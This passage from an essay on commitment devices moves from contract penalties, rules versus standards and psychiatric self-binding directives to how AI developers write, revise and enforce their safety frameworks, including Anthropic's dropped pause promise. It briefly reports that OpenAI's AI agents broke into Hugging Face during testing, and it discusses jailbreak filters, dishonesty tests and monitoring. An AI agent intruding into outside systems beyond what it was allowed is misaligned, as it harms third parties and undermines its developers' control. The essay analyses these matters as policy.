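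Damages also waste less than the penalties in models of fiscal rules, because those penalties hurt society as well as the government. The taxpayer loses 50, but the thrift receives it, so only the lawyers' fees are wasted.

The scheme is weaker, though, at making the people who decide feel the cost of a breach. The members of Congress who voted in 1989 did not pay the damages themselves, and seven years later the courts had still not set the amount. Posner and Vermeule treat a government contract as similar to an entrenching statute, except that the penalty for breaking it is fiscal rather than political. A politician who expects to leave office before the damages are due may find the fiscal penalty much easier to bear. The ruling probably did less to restrain Congress in this case than to help the government make its next contract, because it showed buyers that the government's promises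 were worth something.

### Promises that both sides can cancel

A contract binds only as long as the other party wants it to. The other party usually does, since a thrift, for example, will not give up a promise worth 50 for nothing. But someone who makes a contract purely to control herself cannot rely on this.

Suppose the planner whose unpleasant task is worth −1 to her on the day has promised to pay a friend 3 if she skips it. She would rather do the task than pay him 3, but he knows that he would then get nothing. If she offers him 0.5 to cancel the contract, both are better off, and the task doesn't get done.

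Raising the penalty to 300 would not help, because she would still do the task if the friend refused, and he would still prefer 0.5 to nothing. The commitment holds only if the friend would lose more from the cancellation than she would pay him for it, which here is at most 1. A co-author who would lose 2 without her chapter will turn her down. This is a reason to choose a referee who cares about the result or who can't negotiate. Ulysses' sailors couldn't negotiate because the wax in their ears blocked his offers as well as the song.

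Two people who sign a contract with a clause that forbids changes can still agree to change it. As Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge in New York, wrote in 1919, "The clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other." They can drop even the kind of self-protecting clause that Posner and Vermeule recommend to legislatures. Christine Jolls argued in *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments* (1997) that courts should sometimes enforce clauses that forbid changes, because people may have good reasons to want a contract they can't renegotiate. But the parties would then also be unable to correct an honest mistake, even if both wanted to.

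Courts in English-speaking countries also limit the penalty itself. They usually enforce a clause that fixes compensation in advance if the sum is a reasonable estimate of what the other side would lose. If the sum is much larger and serves to frighten the promisor into performing, they treat the clause as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. The UK Supreme Court relaxed the English rule in 2015, and a clause is now unenforceable only if it is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in performance.

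Judging an agreed payment by the other party's loss works badly for self-control contracts. Suppose a runner promises a friend $1,000 if she walks any part of her training run. Her walking causes him no loss, so almost any sum would count as a penalty. Yet the sum needed to keep her running depends on how tired she will be, which the test ignores. A court may not even reach the penalty question, since he gave her nothing in return for the promise.

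The courts' suspicion of large penalties is partly justified, since people do misjudge themselves when they choose penalties. But the savers in the Philippines mostly chose penalties that were too small, and a doctrine against large ones doesn't prevent that. A trial period and a quiz, like those in the Mysore office, would protect people better.

People can often get round the doctrine by handing over the money first. The smokers in the Philippines had already deposited their stakes, so the bank never had to sue. It also helps to word the contract differently. The Mysore office could have described its contract as a low piece rate with a bonus for reaching the target. The payments would have been the same, and courts rarely object to a bonus.

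### Deciding in advance or afterwards

Anyone drafting a law or a contract must also choose how much of its content to settle beforehand. Louis Kaplow, in *Rules versus Standards* (1992), compares a rule such as "do not drive above 55 miles per hour" with a standard such as "do not drive at an excessive speed". In his terms, lawmakers settle a rule's content before people act, while a judge or another official works out a standard's content afterwards.

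A rule costs more to write because somebody has to find out in advance which speeds are dangerous. A standard costs more to use because each driver has to guess what a judge will think and each judge has to investigate the question afresh. The choice therefore depends heavily on how often the situation arises. Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone has to follow or apply it, while a standard costs 10 to write and 4 each time. Over *n* occasions, the rule is cheaper when

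100 + n < 10 + 4n, or n > 30.

A law applies every time people take advice and obey it, as well as in the few cases that end in court. Speeding is common enough to justify a numerical limit. If one factory might spill a rare chemical once in a century, working out the correct treatment in advance would probably waste lawmakers' effort. The German debt brake follows this pattern, with a numerical limit for ordinary years and a vague standard for emergencies.

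Kaplow separates this question from how detailed a law is. A rule can have many exceptions, and a judge can apply a standard crudely, although people often describe rules as crude and standards as sensitive to circumstances. Lawmakers leave the content open because working it out in advance costs too much. Judges may also turn a standard into a rule over time, as people learn from earlier decisions what to expect.

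Time inconsistency adds a cost that Kaplow's comparison leaves out. A standard differs from discretion because someone other than the tempted person applies it, but that person still does so after the event. If a law limited flood relief to people who had built "reasonably", an official would have to judge this while looking at ruined houses and homeless families. Builders would expect leniency and build. Suppose such leniency costs society a further 2 on each occasion. The rule is then cheaper when 100 + n < 10 + 6n, which means more than 18 occasions. A standard is safest when the person applying it won't be moved by pity, or when nobody has acted in the hope of leniency.

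### Which self has authority

The closest legal parallel to the Ulysses story is in psychiatry. Some people with bipolar disorder know from experience that during a manic episode they will feel wonderful, spend their savings and refuse treatment. They can write a *self-binding directive* while they are well, asking doctors to admit or treat them in a future episode even if they object at the time. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008.

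Tania Gergel and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2021 that 82 per cent of 565 people with bipolar disorder who answered a British survey endorsed the idea. Most of the supporters said that their thinking became distorted when they were ill. The respondents chose to take part, so support may be lower among patients in general, but it is still much stronger than most commitment devices get from the people they are for.

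The directive avoids several problems with other devices. The person who writes it binds only herself, and she often has previous episodes to learn from, unlike the runner who has forgotten the pain. The doctors who carry it out have no reason to release her from it in exchange for payment.

The harder question is why the earlier self should win. Levinson notes in a footnote that it seems wrong for an earlier self to bind a later one by, for example, becoming addicted to drugs. The directive's authority depends on the later self having lost the ability to weigh up the decision, not on the earlier self having come first. Doctors can assess whether she has lost that ability, though imperfectly. If she can still weigh up the decision and no longer wants the treatment, she is in the position of the woman asking for the key to her theological books, and doctors who force treatment on her are siding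 with her earlier self.

The hard cases lie between these two. Early in an episode, a person may understand everything her doctor tells her and still choose differently than she would when well. If doctors wait until she has clearly lost capacity, she may already have lost her job or her marriage, which is what she wrote the directive to prevent. If they step in sooner, they may override someone who has merely changed her mind. One safeguard is to let her cancel the directive only when she is well. Another is to ask her after she recovers whether she is glad the doctors followed it. Her answer isn't conclusive, because she may come to accept whatever happened to her, but if she regrets the treatment, she can at least rewrite the directive before the next episode.

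When a country looks back on a wartime suspension of its citizens' rights, supporters and opponents of the suspension may still disagree about which side was thinking clearly, and there is no equivalent of a doctor whose opinion both would accept.

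## How AI developers write, revise and enforce their safety commitments

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have published promises about what they will do if those systems become dangerous. Each company wrote its own and can rewrite it without anyone else's consent. California and the European Union now require companies to follow what they wrote and explain changes, but let them decide most of the content.

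### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

A *safety framework* is an AI developer's published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its models, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon. Most frameworks rely on what Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk who later joined the developer Anthropic, called *if-then commitments*. The developer promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, the developer will have the stated safeguards in place or delay its work.

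An if-then commitment is a state-contingent rule with the same weakness as the central bank's rule. The developer usually designs and runs the tests, then decides whether a model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. A developer that badly wants to release a model can therefore report whatever facts would justify the release, as the central bank did when tempted.

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, promised to publish thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The promises were voluntary, and the companies agreed to no penalty for breaking them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that published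 a framework after the summit.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The 2023 version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Anthropic would pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. This was a *unilateral commitment*, which binds its maker whatever competitors do.

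The promise had an escape clause from the start. Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments, for example if a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0, in October 2024, added a broader clause in a footnote. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, provided that it acknowledged how much risk AI then posed and pressed the US government to regulate.

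On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short of the policy's first version. It finished one round of tests three days late. It changed one set of tests without updating the policy to match, and in others it omitted some standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, its tests were not designed to provide the promised safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold scale-up. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in each case.

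Version 2.0 then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. Dropping the margin looks like the correction of an honest mistake, because Anthropic had found that nobody could measure such a margin with confidence. The longer interval is harder to judge, because three extra months is far more than was needed to accommodate a three-day delay, but Anthropic says the old schedule had made its teams test often when they should have been improving the tests.

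Anthropic made another revision on 14 May 2025, when it narrowed the list of attackers that its next level of security had to withstand, excluding all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it applied that level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users. That may well be right, but a developer is also most tempted to weaken a safeguard in the days before it takes effect.

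### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026. Two weeks earlier, it had reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research.

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, if AI can dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that even the most powerful states can't steal its models, that malicious employees can't misuse them, and that the models don't have dangerous goals. Anthropic's own plan in that case is to complete ambitious security research projects, log all its critical development work and have AI check the logs, test its models' behaviour systematically, and publish the results.

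The recommendations are the closest successor to the 2023 promise, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because, if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic says previous versions committed it to safeguards regardless of what other developers did, which fairly describes the main text of those versions but not the footnote on rivals.

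Appendix A of the policy contains commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This applies only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can.
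- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of the three requires a delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards, the case that most worries Anthropic. The first is also unlikely to apply if the race stays close. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Anthropic decides for itself whether its evidence about competitors is clear or strong enough, and acknowledges that often it will not know.

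In April 2026, version 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy clarified that the company remains free to pause in other circumstances. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic has since postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, a step that *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) counts among the company's voluntary actions. Anthropic could have done this without a policy, so the clause on pausing adds no commitment.

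Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals with target dates. Anthropic describes these as "not hard commitments" but promises to grade its own progress. It also says it will "strive to avoid" lowering goals simply because it is unable to achieve them. This promise distinguishes lowering a goal because of new information from lowering it because it is hard to meet. The promise is weak because it covers only the Roadmap, and a company that misses a goal can usually find another reason to lower it.

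The archive in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target date of a goal, so outsiders can check whether it changed. One goal was for the company to find ways round its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as effectively as all the outsiders it pays to do so through its bug bounty programme. Anthropic reported reaching this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. But it judged the result itself, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the Roadmap and the company's risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

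### Who can change and enforce Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to the policy. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and no veto over the policy. They can elect a majority of the company's directors, so they could replace directors who weakened the policy, but only after the change had been made.

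Anthropic must publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. It does not have to give advance notice, win a supermajority or get an outsider's consent. Anthropic's board can change the policy in one meeting, whereas a German government that wanted to exceed the debt brake had to persuade parliament and then survive a court challenge.

Anthropic used this freedom four times in the nineteen weeks after version 3.0. Some changes made the policy stricter. Since version 3.2, the trustees can demand an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. But version 3.4 narrowed the audience for fully unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, although the rest still get a version with minimal redactions. The narrower audience matters because employees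 are among the few people who could notice a breach.

Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises not to retaliate. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether it made good decisions. If Anthropic breaks the policy, it must take "appropriate and proportional corrective action", but the policy sets no penalty and Anthropic chooses the action itself.

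Whether a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research depends heavily on how the threshold is defined. Under version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant doubling AI progress, not researchers' productivity. For example, if models normally improved 9-fold in a year, doubled progress would mean about 81-fold. On 8 July 2026, version 3.4 added that a constant or slowing pace would not count, even if it was far faster than it would have been without AI's help.

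A week later, it was already a close call whether the models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report, which covered models as of 15 July, had given a speed-up of less than 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted figures. In the 9-fold example, that would mean about 76-fold progress in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards saying that the models had not crossed the threshold.

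On 9 November, Anthropic reported that its newest model did not seem to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements can both be true because the policy allows Anthropic to count expected acceleration. But they leave it unclear whether Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, on which Appendix A and the strictest rules for outside review depend. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could not have gone further without the safeguards it had set for that threshold. Under version 3.4, reaching the threshold triggers the company's own plans for security, monitoring and reporting, and requires a delay only if the conditions on competitors also hold.

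### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. A model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Company leaders make decisions and change the framework on the recommendation of an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees the process.

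The 2025 version includes an escape clause. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, on the following conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what happened.
- It judges that relaxing its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It announces the change publicly.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

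OpenAI starts with an obligation, but a rival's conduct can release it. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, Anthropic usually has no obligation to delay unless the situation among competitors creates one. OpenAI's clause gives outsiders more to check, because they would at least know when OpenAI had used it. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework again. In July, the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and its new Astra model was nearing the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached that threshold.

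OpenAI does not appear to have published its new framework by mid-November, but *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new practices such as safety reviews before a model moves from one stage to the next and training without live internet access. These are probably stricter than the old practices, and the breach provided new information, so the earlier OpenAI might well have approved of the changes. Until OpenAI publishes the new framework, outsiders can't tell which of these practices it is promising to keep.

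Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" at which the company expects to need stronger protection. In version 2.0, from February 2025, DeepMind describes some of the measures as recommendations for the industry and warns that its adoption of them may depend on whether other companies do the same. Anthropic made a similar division between its own measures and industry recommendations a year later. The next version of DeepMind's framework removed a number from the threshold for AI research. The threshold had referred to progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates, but now refers only to acceleration from historical rates. Zhu points out that DeepMind's announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

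xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, promised a revised version within three months and took six. Its policy is unusually precise in places. It would release a model only if, among other things, the model gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. Outsiders can run that test, which makes the promise easy to check, but a model that lies 49 per cent of the time would pass. xAI has published no account of what changed in any of its revisions.

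### What outsiders can see of a revision

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company could have scored 52 per cent by combining the best practices already in the frameworks. Hardly any company had stated how much risk it would accept, or which capabilities would make it stop development.

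Stelling and colleagues also observed that without a list of changes, outsiders can't tell whether a company has adapted its framework or weakened it. Zhu tried to measure this by collecting every public version of the frameworks that he could find, along with each company's explanation of its revisions, and tracing 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. He counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, strength or consequences, or changed who had to act or what the company would disclose.

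Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent) weakened or removed a commitment, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. Including the 173 new commitments, which are counted separately, lowers that share to about 48 per cent. The lower figure is not obviously better, because a promise to publish another report does not make up for dropping a promise to pause, and Zhu's count gives the two equal weight.

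He then examined what a reader would learn from the company's explanation alone. Of 392 material changes, this time including new commitments, the explanations did not fully identify 64 per cent. If a change counts as disclosed when the company mentioned the general kind of commitment involved, 30 per cent were undisclosed. Companies failed to fully identify 70 per cent of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened them.

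| Revision | Existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated | New commitments | Changes not fully identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 of 57 changes | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 of 60 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | 30 of 32 | 10 | 57% |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 of 24 | 8 | 75% |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 of 16 | 11 | 48% |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 of 27 | 7 | No explanation |
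| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 of 34 | 10 | No explanation |

The best disclosure is a *redline*, a copy of the text with every change marked. Only Anthropic publishes redlines. It has done so for five revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest revision. When Anthropic announced that version, it explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments, but did not mention dropping a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. A determined reader could still find this change by comparing the two versions, which are both public. Such a comparison isn't always possible, because companies replaced nine files with altered text under the same label or address, two of them with material changes.

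Zhu does not claim that companies hide their retreats on purpose. The people who write the explanations may just be proudest of what they added. His figures are also less certain than they look, because he made the coding decisions with help from Claude and language models did all the reliability checks. No other human coded the changes independently. Claude's developer, Anthropic, is among the companies whose policies he studied. When two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty items, they mostly agreed with Zhu about whether commitments had become weaker, but often disagreed about how fully the company had disclosed the change. They put the undisclosed share at 52 and 55 per cent, against his 58 per cent for the same sample. The direction of his findings is therefore probably right, but the percentages could easily be off by several points.

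### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets the state enforce developers' safety commitments. It covers developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, review it every year and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

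The law does little to stop a developer from changing its safety framework. The developer doesn't have to wait before making a material change or get anyone's approval, and it has 30 days afterward to publish the new text and a justification. A developer that expects to break its framework can therefore rewrite it first. The parties to a contract can similarly drop a clause that forbids changes, but only if they all agree.

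New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law, which emphasizes publishing a framework and following it. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

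The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have done. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories must set their own criteria for acceptable risk and proceed with a model only if it meets them. They must reassess their safety frameworks at least every twelve months, explain how and why they changed them, and send each update to the AI Office within five business days. Fines under the Act can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

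Zhu argues that both the Californian and the European duties miss the main problem, because a developer can justify changing its framework without listing the changes. He proposes that the law require either a list of every material change and its direction or a redline. This would take very little work, since a computer can produce a redline in seconds. Critics would find out sooner when a promise was weakened, though weakening it would be no harder.

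Anthropic's case also shows that the promise the public reads may not be the one enforceable by law. The company addresses California's SB 53 in a Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking the policy does not automatically breach the law. The framework's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three texts, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them.

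### Whether fines make promises vaguer

A law that punishes developers for breaking promises they wrote themselves gives them a reason to promise less. A developer could replace "We will delay release until an outside laboratory confirms that the safeguards work" with "We will take appropriate measures," which is almost impossible to break.

Fining developers for breaking specific safety promises can lead them to make vague ones instead. Suppose a specific promise is worth 1.5 more to a developer than a vague one because it attracts customers and staff, but there is a one in five chance that keeping it will cost 10. Without a law, the developer would break the promise in that case and lose 3 in reputation. The expected loss is 0.6, so it makes the specific promise. If a law adds a fine of 5, breaking the promise costs 8 and the expected loss rises to 1.6, so the developer prefers the vague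 promise. A larger fine doesn't help. Once breaking the promise costs more than 10, the developer would keep it, but the expected cost of 2 is still more than 1.5.

Enforcement can also make a specific promise more valuable. After the ruling for the American thrifts, buyers had more reason to trust the government's contracts. If customers and staff trusted an enforceable promise enough to make it worth 2.5, the developer in the example would make the specific promise and keep it when breaking it carried a large fine. The effect of the law depends on how much the developer's audience cares about safety and whether it can tell a specific promise from a vague one. Few customers read safety frameworks, so the first effect is probably stronger for most developers.

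Lawmakers can limit the problem of vague frameworks by requiring every developer to state a threshold, a test and a consequence. But a developer can still choose a threshold that its models will easily meet, as xAI did with its test for dishonesty. To prevent that, someone outside the company has to set the threshold or at least approve it, and the developer is then following a regulation instead of its own promise.

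There is little sign so far that the Californian law has weakened frameworks. In Zhu's data, 78 per cent of changes to existing commitments weakened them before the law took effect and 72 per cent did afterwards, though each period had only a handful of revisions, too few for a firm conclusion. The $1 million fine may also be too small to have much effect in either direction, since it is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

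## Whether the case for rigid rules applies to AI developers

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the Responsible Scaling Policy bound the company to a mast. Ulysses' crew ignored him when he begged to be untied, but Anthropic needed only its own board's approval to drop its promise to pause. Since February 2026, people who follow AI safety have argued about whether the company broke its word and whether it should have made the promise at all.

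### Karnofsky's case for revision

Karnofsky helped devise these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pressing for the change a month later. He thinks a rigid commitment does harm when its author knows too little to write a good one, because it may force the company to do something that nobody by then thinks wise. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) had already compared if-then commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases partly to find out what is wrong with it.

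Karnofsky's main example is security. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the policy's highest thresholds within two years, and people generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once that happened. Karnofsky believes a company could achieve that protection so quickly only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting its models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He thinks either would be a mistake for Anthropic while its competitors carried on.

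He also says that the old policy distorted the company's judgement of risk. Staff had to keep arguing either that a model was below a threshold or that its safeguards met the standard, because any other conclusion could halt the company. He expects more honest risk reports now that a bad finding doesn't trigger a pause.

In Karnofsky's account, the policy's best result came from a goal that was hard but achievable. Anthropic had promised strong protection against *jailbreaks* (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. This took work from many departments with other priorities. Engineers had to build filters and run them cheaply, and somebody had to deal with customers the filters blocked by mistake. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have managed it without something like the policy, though he isn't sure the result was worth the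 effort. He wants the new Roadmap to set more goals of this kind.

### What the critics say

Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was right to announce the change instead of waiting until it needed to break the promise. But he thinks Anthropic did break promises that people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for developers and governments to trust each other later.

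Habryka similarly calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company to answer for having made the promise. He also argues that a pause would have depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea at the time, since they could change the policy if they did not. By this argument, the policy left the decision to their discretion even though it was written as a rule.

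Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could hardly change the policy at will, because the revision took a year of hard work. But the delay came from the difficulty of persuading colleagues rather than from the formal procedure, since Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the following nineteen weeks. Outsiders can't observe that difficulty, and it shrinks as more colleagues come to want the change.

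Some of the dispute is about what "commitment" means. When a critic complained that the original policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. After the 2026 revision, he said he had meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that they would never move. His clarification is coherent, because a company can state a rule precisely and still find it easy to change. But his earlier reply quoted the words "we commit to pause", and a reader could reasonably have taken it as a promise not to move the lines.

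Sam Bowman, also at Anthropic, says the company misjudged how much cooperation and regulation to expect, and that the new commitments give outsiders more they can verify. The risk reports and outside reviews do give them more to verify, but they don't resolve the complaint about the pause, because telling outsiders more about a danger doesn't commit the company to stop.

### How well the conditions hold

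A rigid rule is useful when its author can foresee a temptation, and AI developers face an obvious one. After paying to train a model, a developer has to judge whether it is too dangerous to release, perhaps with a rival about to release something similar. The stock market may add to the pressure. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and Scripps News describes the company as trying to keep its safety values while managing Wall Street's expectations. OpenAI has also filed confidentially to go public.

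A safety promise also brings some of its benefits before the developer has to keep it. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. Once they have joined, the company is like a government that is tempted to stop honouring patents once it has the inventions. The comparison is imperfect, because employees can leave and future recruits can see whether the company keeps its promises.

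Writing a trigger that outsiders can verify is much harder. Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. According to Karnofsky, more than nine months of further work, including a large randomised trial, did not produce compelling evidence that the risk was high either. When the evidence is this uncertain, a promise to pause "when models become dangerous" largely leaves the decision to the developer's own judgement. Outsiders can more easily check a date, or whether a named evaluator has approved a test.

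Unforeseen changes have been large too. Anthropic wrote its first policy when the prospects for strict regulation seemed near their peak. Political interest then faded, but revived in 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the inflation model, a rigid rule beats discretion when temptation is large relative to shocks. For AI developers both are large, and nobody can measure either well enough to compare them. This favours limits on the most extreme actions, like the cap that let the decision-maker choose anything below it, over a rule that fixes every response.

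The inflation model also gives equal weight to errors in either direction. A developer that pauses needlessly loses money and falls behind its competitors, but a catastrophe could be permanent, so there is good reason to accept some needless pauses. However, if a careful developer's pause lets a careless one take the lead, the pause might make a catastrophe more likely. Much of the disagreement about unilateral promises is about how likely that is.

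People seem to have relied on Anthropic's promise, although the evidence is mostly private. Ruben Bloom, who helps run LessWrong, says Anthropic employees first told him not to worry because the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and later pointed to the policy instead. Karnofsky has asked who promised what and who made important plans because of it, and says he has seen few specifics. Some people probably chose jobs or gave their support partly because of the policy, but outsiders can't tell how many.

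The promise relied mainly on the prospect of embarrassment for enforcement. Newspapers reported this change prominently, yet investors valued Anthropic at $2 trillion on its first day of trading nine months later. Investors may care less about the promise than employees or regulators do, in which case they are the wrong group to rely on to enforce it.

AI developers face the problem that commitment devices are meant to solve. But a promise to pause at a certain danger level is a poor commitment device when the developer both measures the danger and can redefine the level.

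### Learning or temptation?

Some of Anthropic's reasons for dropping the promise do better than others on the test of whether its earlier self, given the same information, would have approved.

The difficulty of measuring risk is a good reason to change the triggers in the first policies. The people who wrote those policies expected tests to show more clearly when a model had become dangerous, and with better information they would have written different triggers. They might still have kept the pause, though, because someone who can't tell whether a model is safe could also demand proof of safety before going further.

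The argument that the required security was out of reach is weaker. Anthropic had promised to pause if its models outpaced its safeguards, so learning that they soon would mostly meant learning that the promise was about to apply. Similarly, the planner with the unpleasant task learns nothing new if she finds on day 1 that it is unpleasant. But the likely length of the pause may have been a surprise, and someone who would have accepted a delay of months might have refused one of years.

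Competitors' behaviour was also foreseeable. In 2023, METR's introduction to such policies discussed how careful developers might slow down while others rushed ahead. It suggested an escape clause allowing a developer to continue if it said openly that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic initially wrote a much narrower clause. The weakness of political support was more surprising, although Karnofsky himself says it had been clear for some time by 2026.

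Whether the earlier planner would have approved the change also depends on whom we ask. Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never one of his main aims, so he would presumably have accepted it. But some employees told Habryka that they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers, and they might have refused. In that respect Anthropic resembles Strotz's family of brothers more than a single person giving in to temptation.

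Risk assessments really were distorted, but the distortion was a sign of temptation. If staff felt pressure to find that a model was below a threshold, a developer could relieve that pressure by removing the consequences of crossing the threshold, or by keeping them and letting an outsider make the finding. Karnofsky supports outside review, but in early 2026 he thought it was too experimental for Anthropic to commit to it sooner.

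The same test applies to other developers. OpenAI says it may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model, and Google DeepMind warns that its own measures may depend on other companies. Both conditions also rest on competition that everyone could foresee, but the companies at least stated them in advance. xAI has not explained its revisions, so outsiders can't apply the test to it.

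OpenAI's plan to rewrite its framework after the Hugging Face breach does better. In The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says that the older frameworks dealt mainly with releasing finished models, but the industry now also needs to make development and testing safe. The breach happened during testing, so OpenAI had good reason to learn this. The new practices also slow the company down, so a developer giving in to temptation would be unlikely to choose them.

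### Time inconsistency and rivalry

The argument about competitors would matter even if a developer's preferences never changed and nothing surprised it. Two simple games separate the problem of competition from time inconsistency. In each, two developers choose whether to pause or race, and the numbers measure how well the outcome suits the developer making the choice.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
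|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 4 |
| It pauses alone | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |

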